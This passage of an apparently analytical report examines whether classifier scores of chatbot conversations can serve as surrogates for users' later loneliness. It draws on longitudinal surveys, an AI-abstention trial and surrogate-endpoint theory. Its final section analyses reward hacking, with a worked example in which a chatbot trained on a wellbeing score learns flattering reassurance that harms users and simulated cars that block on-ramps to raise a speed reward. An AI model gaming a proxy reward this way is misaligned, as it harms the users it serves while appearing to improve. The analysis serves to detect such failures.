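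| Hull and colleagues | 286 | Share of clinical content | Depression score (PHQ-9) | Depression first, conversations after | β = 0.26 |
| Van Swearingen and colleagues | 1,284 | Active days, no transcript labels | Life satisfaction, relationships, sleep, days out | Same four weeks, adjusted for first answers | 0.6–1.2% of remaining variance |

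## What year-long surveys and breaks from AI show about outcomes

Researchers can study how chatbot use affects people without reading any conversations, by surveying the same users for a year or paying some of them to stop using AI for a while. These studies indicate how large a change a classifier would have to predict, how quickly the change appears and which kinds of use lead to it, but they can't validate the classifier.

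### A year on Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. The questionnaires measured how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them. The wellbeing score covered the same six topics as the one in Zhang and colleagues' study of donated chats.

People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later (β = 0.43). They also tended to use them more for companionship by then (β = 0.32), even after adjustment for their initial companionship use. Someone whose early chats were mostly playful could therefore come to treat the chatbot as a companion, and a classifier score from the early months would not reflect that change.

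Early engagement had little direct connection with later wellbeing. After adjustment for starting wellbeing and later engagement, the coefficients were −0.03 for intensity, −0.03 for companionship and −0.04 for confiding, and none was statistically significant. The p-value for intensity implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.12 to 0.06, so intensity could still have a small effect.

The researchers did find an indirect link. People who were more engaged at the start tended to be more engaged later, and those more engaged later had lower wellbeing. Multiplying the two coefficients gives −0.03 for intensity and −0.02 for companionship and confiding.

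A company trying to forecast wellbeing would need the sum of the direct and indirect links, because it can't know how much someone will be using the chatbot a year from now. For intensity, the sum is about −0.06, so if two users start with the same wellbeing, the one whose use is a standard deviation higher would end the year about 0.06 standard deviations worse off. That is close to the median of about 0.07 for forecasts of this kind across psychology, but it accounts for less than half a percent of the variance in wellbeing. A classifier could do better if it identified the harmful part of people's use.

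The study lost 63% of its sample, mainly because about 60% of the original participants had left Prolific, the recruitment website. Nearly everyone the researchers could still reach took part, which makes the loss less worrying. However, those who returned had used chatbots less intensively at the start, so the study provides weaker evidence about the heaviest users. The researchers corrected for this with a Heckman selection model, as Zhang and colleagues did for donated transcripts. The correction is more credible than in Zhang and colleagues' study because the model of who returned included the number of tasks people had completed on Prolific, which probably has little to do with wellbeing.

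### Two surveys can't show what came first

*Living with AI Companions* explains the link between engagement and wellbeing partly by displacement, in which time with a chatbot replaces time with people. In the second survey, more engaged users spent less time with others in person (β between −0.14 and −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The product of these two associations is about −0.02.

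But the researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, along with later engagement and wellbeing. As in the OpenAI and MIT trial, people may have lost contact with friends for other reasons and then turned to the chatbot. Multiplying −0.17 by 0.14 gives about −0.02 whether chatbot use reduces contact or a loss of contact increases chatbot use, so the result can't be used to tell which happened.

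Displacement also explains less of the link than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes lower in-person contact as the main explanation, but after adjusting for contact, the coefficient for intensity is still −0.06, more than twice the size of the indirect effect through contact (−0.02). The −0.06 narrowly misses statistical significance, but it could still reflect a real association.

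To test the proposed chain, researchers would need to measure engagement first, contact later and wellbeing later still. *Are Competence Beliefs or Value Beliefs More Important for STEM Career Aspirations?*, a study of career plans, makes the general point that researchers who measure at only two time points have to rely on assumptions they can't test.

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* used three surveys and found links between support and loneliness in opposite directions. Students who felt more supported by chatbots in the second survey tended to be less lonely in the third. But feeling supported also predicted more social anxiety in the next survey, which predicted more loneliness. Three surveys can't rule out an unmeasured cause, and the paper presents these links as predictions, not as effects of chatbots.

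### Loneliness also leads people to chatbots

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys. At each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents had used chatbots in the previous four months for social purposes, such as regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

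People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to report more social chatbot use in the next, and people whose social use increased tended to report more isolation four months later. Folk told 404 Media, a technology news site, that both effects were small and about the same size. He cautioned against calling the pattern a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could be driving their chatbot use.

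A major life event, such as a breakup or a move to a new city, might increase both isolation and chatbot use. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that major life events did not predict a later increase in chatbot use, which makes them a less likely explanation for the link between the two. A gradual cause such as worsening depression could still increase both.

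The result also depended on how Folk and Dunn measured loneliness. They measured emotional isolation with a single question. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that people's sense of connection is more stable, so technology is less likely to change it within months. The difference could also be due to chance, since the analyses were exploratory. A classifier might therefore predict answers to one loneliness question but not scores on a longer scale.

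Reverse causation, in which loneliness leads to chatbot use, can make a classifier appear to detect harm. If lonely people turn to chatbots for companionship and stay lonely, their companionship use will predict later isolation even if chatbots have no effect on anyone. A company could then use the classifier to find people likely to be lonely later, but discouraging them from using the chatbot for companionship would not help them.

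### Relief after a conversation

A week-long experiment gives reason to doubt that a better mood after a chat means less loneliness later. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants' average loneliness fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 afterwards (d = 0.20), but the drop tended to get smaller as the week went on. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), a review by one of the researchers on that experiment, describes the relief as acute and says it did not build up across sessions.

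UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week experiment in which students texted a supportive chatbot, texted another first-year student or wrote a one-sentence daily journal. Students reported less negative mood after using the chatbot than after journaling, but over the two weeks the chatbot reduced loneliness no more than the journal did. Only texting another student reduced it more. De Freitas objects that students paired with a person had briefly met their partner face to face, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier chats. These objections affect the comparison between person and chatbot more than the finding that the chatbot improved mood, but not loneliness, compared with journaling.

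### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Participants had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, a condition that may have excluded the people most dependent on it.

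A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Among those who finished, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group kept to their break. The table shows how the two-week group differed from the one-day group. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the longer break had no effect.

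| Outcome | Difference, in standard deviations | p |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | 0.02 |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | 0.02 |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Social interactions per day | +0.15 | 0.01 |
| Time spent socializing per day | +0.13 | 0.08 |
| Time spent working per day | −0.05 | 0.58 |

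The extra social contact built up gradually over the two weeks, but the average difference between the groups in time spent socializing was not statistically significant. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on participants' emotional state or broader wellbeing.

Loneliness was still lower two weeks after people could use AI again. The estimated drop was larger then (−0.16) than during the break, but this is not good evidence that the benefit grew, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily (about −0.19 to −0.01 during the break and −0.30 to −0.03 afterwards). Dolan (2026) points out in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* that the drop during the break was only about a third of the smallest difference the study was designed to detect.

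Participants knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, and some may have expected to feel more sociable. The researchers gave the control group a one-day break partly to make the study's purpose harder to guess, but expectations may still have affected answers to the follow-up survey. The two-week group reported using AI much less than the one-day group did (β = −0.43), but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage records, recorded use did not differ significantly between the groups. The records are noisy and the people who shared them may be unusual, but if participants overstated how much their habits had changed, they may also have overstated how much less lonely they were.

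More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26%), where the bonus was $5.71, than the two-week group (14%), where it was $80. Weighting participants to adjust for dropout gave similar results. The experiment is reasonable evidence for a small effect, and better evidence about cause than the surveys because it determined at random who stopped using AI.

### Loneliness without emotional conversations

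Most participants (84.4%) used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversation histories concerned relationships or personal reflection. If practical use can make people lonelier, a classifier that detects emotional content could miss much of the effect.

Suppose a man who used to phone his mother for recipes and ask a colleague for help with spreadsheets now asks ChatGPT instead. His transcripts contain a lentil soup recipe and a formula, and no wellbeing classifier would flag either. But he has lost the phone calls in which his mother might have asked about his week. During their break from AI, some participants described the reverse, such as asking relatives for recipes or talking through ideas with colleagues.

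Only a minority gave these accounts. When Zhao and colleagues asked the two-week group how their social interactions had changed, 41.5% of responses described an improvement and 42.3% little or no change. Only 7.7% explicitly mentioned turning to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI. Another 9.2% credited more free time or fewer distractions, which a break from any absorbing app might bring.

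The researchers also tested whether social contact one week into the break accounted for part of the difference in loneliness at the end. They found small indirect effects through time spent socializing (−0.025) and satisfaction with social interactions (−0.054). The order of measurement is better than in the Character.AI study because the researchers measured contact before final loneliness. But the analysis was exploratory, and they had randomly assigned the break, not the socializing. People whose week was going well for other reasons might have both socialized more and become less lonely.

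Emotional conversations may also have caused the effect, even though they were uncommon. If it came entirely from the 15.6% of participants who did not use ChatGPT mainly for productivity, their loneliness must have fallen by about 0.6 standard deviations, which seems too much for a two-week break. But about 80% of participants had used AI for social purposes at some point. An average drop of 0.12 or 0.13 standard deviations among them would be enough to produce the effect, and the published results don't rule that out. The experiment makes it plausible that the effect came from stopping practical use, but doesn't prove it.

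Classifiers would struggle to detect when users stop asking other people for help. About a fifth of the participants said they had never used AI for social purposes. Their activation rates for emotional reliance should all be close to zero, so that classifier couldn't distinguish those who had stopped asking others from those who hadn't. A developer could write a new classifier that flags questions the user might have taken to a friend or colleague, but it would probably flag many harmless requests, and a transcript rarely shows whether the user had anyone to ask.

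The break's effect on loneliness was also no larger for people who reported using AI for more minutes a day, whereas in the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who spent more minutes tended to lose more social contact. The effect was larger for people with older ChatGPT accounts (β = −0.11 for the interaction). Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over time. If so, a classifier's test results from new users may not apply to established ones, and the classifier has to predict outcomes better than simple facts such as account age do.

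### Three weeks with Replika

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. At the end, the 78 people who had completed the chatbot task and the 77 who had completed the word-game task did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a questionnaire score covering relationships, belonging and support.

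The average effect may well be near zero, but a study with groups of this size could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. It would usually miss an effect as small as the one in the abstention experiment. The study makes a large average effect unlikely, at least for people who start using Replika because a researcher asked them to.

The chatbot group reported wanting company, support or someone to talk to more than the word-game group did after one week (1.95 versus 1.46 on a 1-to-5 scale) and after two weeks, but the difference was gone by day 21. A classifier could easily count a message such as "I wish I had someone to talk to" as a sign of loneliness, yet the groups' loneliness scores did not differ significantly at any point.

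An average effect can be near zero even when some people benefit and others are harmed, so Guingrich and Graziano also looked at who was affected. People who began with a stronger desire to connect tended to see Replika as more humanlike (rank correlation ρ = 0.40). Those who saw it as more humanlike tended to report a greater effect on their relationships and social interactions (ρ = 0.52) and to describe that effect as positive.

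These were participants' own judgments of the chatbot's influence, but people who saw Replika as more humanlike did not score significantly differently on the social health questionnaire. Some of the correlation may also reflect how people answer surveys, because word-game players who attributed more humanlike qualities to their games also reported larger effects on their social lives (ρ = 0.33). A classifier that detected users treating a chatbot as a person might therefore predict which users say the chatbot changed their relationships, but not whether those relationships changed.

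The researchers used loneliness, self-esteem, neuroticism, social health and mental health conditions to divide the chatbot group into 31 more vulnerable people and 47 less vulnerable ones. The two subgroups reported social effects of similar size, though they were too small to rule out a considerable difference. Loneliness at the start did not predict who saw the chatbot as humanlike (ρ = 0.03).

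At the end of the trial, Guingrich and Graziano collected the Replika conversations of participants who agreed to share them. Researchers could score these conversations and compare the scores with four rounds of loneliness questionnaires, but for at most 78 people.

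## When a score can stand in for an outcome

A classifier score can be good at predicting users' later loneliness and still be useless for judging new versions of a chatbot. If a larger study found that scores do predict loneliness, a company might want to judge each new version by its effect on the score, without waiting months for the outcome.

Suppose a chatbot has no effect on anyone's loneliness, and lonely people write lonelier messages. A loneliness classifier flags 20% of lonely users' conversations and 4% of other users'. The company then releases a version that discourages talk about feelings, and the rates fall to 10% and 2%. The classifier still distinguishes the two groups, since it flags lonely users' conversations five times as often, but the average score has halved without anyone becoming less lonely.

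### Heart drugs that suppressed a warning sign

Medicine has a well-known case of this mistake. Heart attack survivors whose hearts produce extra, early beats are at greater risk of sudden death. *Preliminary report* (1989), an early account of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), explains that some drugs suppress these beats, but doctors did not know whether the drugs also reduced the risk.

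The CAST researchers enrolled only patients whose extra beats a drug could suppress, then randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs in the trial, had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). The researchers stopped using both drugs because of the deaths.

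Extra heartbeats did predict death, but suppressing them with drugs did not save lives. The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), attributes 43 deaths in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group to abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Fainting, heart failure and other nonfatal problems were equally common in both groups, so tracking them would not have revealed the harm either.

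### How a better score can hide harm

A treatment can improve a surrogate and still make the outcome worse, even when better values of the surrogate go with better outcomes. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the researcher VanderWeele proposed for judging how likely the paradox is, and each has a chatbot equivalent.

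The treatment might harm users without affecting the surrogate. For example, a new version could discourage emotional reliance but answer everyday questions so well that users stop asking their friends. Their scores would improve while their social contact fell.

A third factor may explain the correlation between the surrogate and the outcome. For example, users with low scores may be less lonely because more of them live with a partner. A colder chatbot could lower everyone's score without changing whether they live with a partner, and could also take away some comfort.

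A treatment might change the surrogate score in one group of people, while the score matters for the outcome in another. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 users write warmly to everyone, and their loneliness doesn't depend on how much they confide in a chatbot. A more reserved version of the chatbot lowers the classifier's activation rate for them by 10 percentage points. The other 100 respond by seeking more reassurance, so their rate rises by 20 points, and each 10-point rise makes them 0.2 points lonelier. Across all 1,000 users, the average rate falls by 7 points and average loneliness rises by 0.04 points. A higher score never makes anyone less lonely in this example, yet a company that checked only the average score would release the harmful version.

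Researchers have since looked for ways to detect the problem. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) reviews this work, including conditions that researchers can check in data and limits on the share of people for whom a good surrogate result could mask harm.

### Prentice's conditions for a chatbot

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measure is a surrogate only if a test of whether treatments differ on it is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. For a chatbot, the treatment is the model version, the surrogate is the classifier score and the outcome is later loneliness. The central condition is then

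P(later loneliness | score, version) = P(later loneliness | score).

In other words, once researchers know a user's score, knowing which version the user had should not improve their forecast of the outcome. The table lists this condition and the other two.

| Prentice's condition | For a chatbot | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Given the surrogate, the outcome does not depend on the treatment | Users with the same score are equally lonely later, whichever version they had | The new version changes how people write, or affects their friendships by another route |
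| The surrogate predicts the outcome | Users with higher scores tend to be lonelier later | The classifier detects only a warm writing style |
| The treatment's effects on the surrogate alter the average outcome | The version's effects on users' scores do not cancel out | Some users' scores rise and others' fall, leaving average loneliness the same |

A study that correlates scores with later loneliness tests only whether the surrogate predicts the outcome. In the example that opened this section, the score passes that test but fails the central condition, because the same score goes with different levels of loneliness in the two versions. A lonely user of the new version has a rate of 10%. A user of the old version with that rate is probably less lonely, since lonely users of the old version averaged 20%.

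The central condition is especially hard to meet with yes-or-no labels. Prentice considered using a diagnosis of advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for death in trials of screening. "Advanced" has to be defined broadly enough that women without the diagnosis have almost no risk of dying from the disease, but narrowly enough that screening makes no further difference to survival among women with the diagnosis.

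A label for emotional reliance has the same difficulty. If it covers only extreme cases, a new version of the chatbot could make many users mildly dependent without changing their labels. If it covers any sign of missing the chatbot, a new version could reduce severe dependence to mild dependence, and the labels would still stay the same. Prentice suggests adding more response categories for tumors that shrink without disappearing, and graded labels might help with reliance too.

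With data on scores, versions and later loneliness, researchers could test the central condition by predicting loneliness from the score and the version together. The condition fails if the version still helps predict loneliness, but a study that finds no such effect may just be too small to detect it. The comparison can also mislead in the same way as holding minutes of use constant, because the version affects the score.

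Prentice also makes a surrogate's validity depend on the treatments being compared. For example, blood pressure might be a valid surrogate for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a score validated for changes in a chatbot's tone might not be valid when the company gives the chatbot a longer memory.

Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding measures that meet the definition and cited a large trial that improved patients' blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for researchers, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

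### Why three versions of ChatGPT cannot decide the matter

The OpenAI and MIT trial collected scores and outcomes for users of three chatbot versions, but the published analyses don't test whether outcomes still differ by version among users with the same score. They allow only a comparison of group averages, and the revised analysis detected no significant effect of the versions on outcomes.

That result doesn't rule out a useful score. The engaging voice's replies showed empathy about 14 percentage points more often than the neutral voice's, a difference of roughly 0.64 standard deviations. If each standard deviation of empathy changed dependence by 0.1 standard deviations, the two groups' dependence would differ by 0.06 standard deviations, well below the smallest difference the trial could reliably detect, which was about 0.15.

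Which version of the chatbot looks best also depends on the classifier. Fang and colleagues used 18 extra classifiers for helpful and socially improper behavior by the chatbot, and the text version did well on these. It reminded users of the value of human connection in 23% of its messages, more than either voice version did, and ignored users' boundaries in only 3%, compared with 14% for the engaging voice. But text users were also the most likely to seek support and to use the chatbot to relieve loneliness, which a developer might count against the text version.

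Three versions can be ranked in only six ways. If the 18 extra classifiers and the 25 in EmoClassifiersV1 ranked the versions at random, about seven of the 43 would match the order of the outcomes, and about seven more would reverse it. A researcher who searched for a classifier that matched the outcomes would probably find several by chance.

Another problem is that the versions differed in many other ways. People averaged an estimated 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Fang and colleagues suggest that people may confide more in text because they can type privately in public places, and that the voice versions may have seemed to ignore boundaries because they cut people off. Either effect could change a score but have little to do with how the chatbot handles emotion. Three groups provide only two independent comparisons, too few to separate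 all these explanations.

### Validation across many experiments

Cancer researchers compare many randomized trials to test whether a surrogate measure can stand in for an outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of evidence. Individual-level surrogacy means that patients with better values of the surrogate tend to have better outcomes. Trial-level surrogacy means that treatments with larger effects on the surrogate tend to have larger effects on the outcome. A company that uses a wellbeing score to judge a new chatbot needs trial-level evidence that chatbot changes with larger effects on the score tend to have larger effects on users' long-term outcomes.

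To test for it, researchers plot each experiment as a point, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on the horizontal axis and its effect on the outcome on the vertical axis. They then fit a line and calculate R², the share of the variation in outcome effects that the line accounts for. The table shows invented results for six changes to a chatbot, each tested against the existing version.

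| Change to the chatbot | Effect on activation rate (percentage points) | Effect on loneliness with a good surrogate (standard deviations) | Effect on loneliness with a poor surrogate (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −8 | −0.09 | +0.03 |
| B | −4 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| C | −2 | −0.03 | +0.04 |
| D | +2 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| E | +4 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| F | +8 | +0.08 | −0.03 |

With the good surrogate, R² is 0.98, and each one-point fall in the activation rate goes with a fall in loneliness of about 0.01 standard deviations. The company could reasonably predict that a similar change lowering the rate by 5 points would lower loneliness by about 0.05 standard deviations. R² is only 0.02 with the poor surrogate, so the company can't use the score to predict which changes will reduce loneliness. The correlation between users' scores and their loneliness could be the same in both cases.

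Breast cancer trials provide examples of both a poor surrogate and a good one. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with no detectable tumor left after drug treatment before surgery (a complete response) had less than half the rate of relapse, death and similar events of other patients (hazard ratio 0.44). But the trial-level R² was only 0.03 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.25), so knowing how much a treatment increased the number of complete responses gave almost no information about its long-term benefit. In a different group of breast cancer patients, survival without a return of the disease was a much better surrogate for overall survival. Its trial-level R² was 0.85 in eight trials with 21,480 patients, after the researchers excluded one outlying trial.

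Buyse and colleagues think the most important reason for such failures may be that doctors act on the surrogate. If patients whose tumors remain get more aggressive treatment afterwards, patients given a drug that eliminates fewer tumors may survive just as well. A chatbot company could create the same problem by offering extra help to users its classifier flags. A version of the chatbot that led to more flags would also lead to more help, and its users might end up no worse off.

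A surrogate can also stop working as treatments change. For advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease worsened had a trial-level R² of 0.98 in 10 older trials but 0.46 in a later analysis of 22 trials. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the relationship can weaken as more treatments become available after the disease worsens. Chatbots change much faster than cancer drugs, so a company would probably need to recheck its score often.

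*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. According to the paper, platforms with more than 10 million monthly users already run at least 10,000 experiments a year.

The paper also describes how chance can create a false relationship across experiments. If a company randomly splits its users into two groups and gives both the same chatbot, one group will by chance have slightly more lonely people. That group will tend to have a higher activation rate and higher loneliness. After 100 such splits, the plotted points will slope upward even though the company has changed nothing. One solution is to divide each experiment's users randomly into two halves, then measure the effect on the score in one half and the effect on the outcome in the other, so that the two chance errors are unrelated.

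### Combining early measures into a surrogate index

A company with few long experiments might combine a short experiment with older data. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe how to do this. From the older data, researchers build a formula that predicts the long-term outcome from several early measures. They apply the formula to everyone in the new experiment and compare the average predictions for the two groups. In the simplest case,

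estimated long-term effect = sum of (coefficient of each early measure × the treatment's effect on that measure).

For example, older data might show that loneliness after six months rises by 0.004 points for each percentage point of activation rate and by 0.01 points for each daily minute of use. If a new version lowers the activation rate by 5 points but adds 4 minutes a day, the estimated effect on loneliness is

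0.004 × (−5) + 0.01 × 4 = +0.02 points.

The activation rate alone would have suggested an improvement. Using several measures makes the index more likely to capture all the ways a new version affects people, but the estimate is correct only under three assumptions.

**Unconfoundedness** means that the people who get the new version are comparable to those who get the old one, apart from characteristics the researchers have measured. Random assignment ensures this for any model, however new.

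**Surrogacy** is Prentice's central condition, applied to all the early measures together. A new model would violate this condition by affecting loneliness in a way that none of these measures detects, for instance by replacing calls to friends without increasing minutes of use.

**Comparability** means that the early measures predict the outcome the same way in the older data and the new experiment. A newly trained model threatens this most directly, since the older conversations were with a different model. If the new model ends every chat by asking how the user feels, people will mention their feelings out of politeness, and a positive label will no longer mean what it did before. Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. Clicks may predict purchases when advertisements are informative, but clickbait attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product.

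The paper also works out how large the errors can be. When only surrogacy fails, the error depends on how much outcomes differ between treatments among people with the same early measures. It is smaller when those measures nearly identify which treatment a person received. A small change to a chatbot would barely alter the scores, so they would be poor predictors of which version a person used and would do little to reduce the error. If a new version makes users 0.05 points lonelier at every score but hardly changes the scores, the index will miss almost all of the 0.05.

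The two datasets can't show whether the assumptions hold, because researchers don't know both the treatment and the long-term outcome for anyone in them. Athey and colleagues therefore tested the method on a job-training program whose results they already knew. In Riverside, California, the program raised average employment over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. An index based on the first 18 months, with a formula built from three other places in California, gave an estimate of 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect in those 18 months would last gave an estimate of 11.7 points.

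This success is encouraging, but the early measures were employment, earnings and welfare payments, and the first 18 months also counted toward the nine-year average. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to use loneliness questionnaires from the first two months to predict loneliness after a year. A classifier's labels are a much less direct measure, so they would need their own test.

### What Netflix learned from 200 experiments

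Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test on recommender systems, which choose what to show each user. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, they examined 200 Netflix experiments on personalization, with 1,098 test groups. They used the first 14 days of a daily measure to predict its average over 63 days, then checked whether the predicted and actual averages led to the same conclusion about each change.

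Conclusions from the 14-day index and the 63-day results agreed about 95% of the time, according to the paper, although its other figures imply at most about 92.5%. High agreement was easy to achieve because about 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant. Of the changes that the index favored, 79% also had a significant benefit at 63 days. The index favored only 65% of the changes with such a benefit, but none that proved significantly harmful.

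This is good evidence that two weeks of a measure can stand in for two months of the same measure, partly because the longer average includes the first two weeks. It provides little evidence about wellbeing. The paper doesn't name the daily measure, but Netflix recorded it for its members over time, and it was probably a form of continued use. A related Netflix paper, *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), used 123 experiments that aimed to increase engagement.

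Early results can be the opposite of later ones, even when the goal is continued use. The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop considered such reversals rare, but more common for changes to content quality. When YouTube showed fewer videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, people watched 0.5% less after three weeks, but more than a comparison group after three months. Facebook sent some users fewer, more relevant notifications, and they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year.

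The experts agreed that a company can't validate a surrogate index without running some long experiments. Netflix, YouTube and Facebook could measure continued use from their own records. To validate a score against loneliness, a chatbot company would also have to survey the people in its experiments.

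## What weak correlations imply for using scores as reward

A chatbot company may want to train on a wellbeing score before it has run the long experiments that would test the score as a surrogate for later wellbeing. Under favorable assumptions, training on a score that has a weak positive correlation with later wellbeing should improve the chatbot slightly. But if those assumptions fail, training can lead to harm even though the correlation was positive beforehand.

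### Choosing the best of 16 responses

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimize a score. The chatbot writes n responses to one message, a classifier scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Suppose that score and benefit are jointly normal across possible responses, so both follow bell curves and average benefit rises in a straight line with the score. If their correlation is r, the highest-scoring of 16 responses will on average be 1.77 standard deviations above the mean in score and 1.77r above it in benefit, which is a gain in benefit of 0.18 standard deviations when r = 0.1.

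| Responses compared | Rise in score | Rise in benefit at r = 0.1 | Rise in benefit at r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.32 | 0.97 |

At r = 0.1, the highest-scoring of 16 responses does the user more good than a randomly chosen one only about 55% of the time. The gain may also be tiny, because it is proportional to the standard deviation of benefit across responses to the same message. If the choice of one response typically changes a user's loneliness six months later by a thousandth of a point, picking the highest-scoring of 16 improves it by less than a fifth of that on average. Such gains might add up over hundreds of messages, or later messages might cancel them.

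The linear relationship between score and outcome also has to hold at the highest scores. If most responses that score more than 1.5 standard deviations above average are flattery that the classifier overrates, the highest-scoring of 16 responses could be worse for the user than a typical response, even though r is positive across all responses.

Finally, r has to be measured across alternative responses to the same user. The correlation of about 0.16 from donated ChatGPT histories was measured across different users, so it can't be used as r. A classifier that reads only the user's messages would give all 16 responses the same score, because they all follow the same messages.

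### How a positive correlation can turn into harm

Suppose that responses differ in two ways. Let a be how much real help a response gives and b how much reassuring wording it contains. Across the responses of the untrained chatbot, a and b are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The classifier gives credit for both, but reassurance does users slight harm:

score = 0.6a + 0.8b

benefit = 0.5a − 0.2b + noise

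Anderson and colleagues give an example of how reassurance could do harm. A user keeps asking about ambiguous romantic signals, and the chatbot keeps answering that the other person is probably just busy. One such answer may be fine, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the situation.

The covariance of score and benefit is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.14. If the noise brings the variance of benefit to 1, the correlation is also 0.14. The table shows what happens to users when the company optimizes the score in three ways.

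| Method | Change in a | Change in b | Change in score | Change in benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 responses | +1.06 | +1.41 | +1.77 | +0.25 |
| Training that mostly adds reassurance | +0.30 | +3.00 | +2.58 | −0.45 |
| Training that raises a and b in the ratio 3 to 4 | +1.81 | +2.41 | +3.01 | +0.42 |

Best-of-16 sampling helps because it can only choose among responses that the chatbot already writes, and the ones with high scores tend to contain both more help and more reassurance. Training can increase reassurance without increasing help, because a chatbot can learn to add "You're doing so well" to every response much more easily than it can learn to give better advice. In this example, training helps users only if it raises a by more than 0.4 times as much as it raises b.

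Measuring the correlation again after training might not reveal the harm. If training changes the averages of a and b but not how much they vary, the correlation across the new chatbot's responses is still +0.14. Its higher-scoring responses are still better for users than its lower-scoring ones, but all its responses contain more reassurance than before.

### What a limit on drift can guarantee

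Developers usually penalize a model for drifting too far from its starting behavior. The standard measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = average of log(new probability / starting probability),

where the average is over responses that the new model writes. It is zero if training has changed nothing. The hope is that the score remains a good guide as long as responses resemble the ones for which it was a good guide.

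In the two-feature example, a KL limit doesn't determine whether users gain or lose. If training changes only the averages, the harmful and beneficial kinds of training in the table both have a KL of about 4.5. Perfect optimization would lead to the beneficial kind, because it also scores higher. Real training may not if better advice is harder to learn than reassurance.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define the problem more generally. They call a reward an r-correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that arise under a starting policy, which is the system's behavior before training. They define reward hacking as optimizing for the proxy and getting less true reward than the starting policy did. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars help manage traffic and are rewarded for the average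 speed of all vehicles. Higher speed normally goes with shorter journeys, but the cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving freely while other drivers waited indefinitely.

The definition covers all situations together. A wellbeing score could therefore qualify as a proxy just by distinguishing lonely users from others.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on the change in true reward. For a chatbot, it is

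benefit gain ≥ (1/r) × (score gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

with both gains in standard deviations under the starting model. The symbol χ² (chi-squared) stands for another measure of drift, the average of the probability ratio itself, minus 1. It penalizes unusual responses far more than KL does. If training makes a response 1,000 times as likely, the logarithm in KL is only 6.9, but the ratio in χ² is 1,000.

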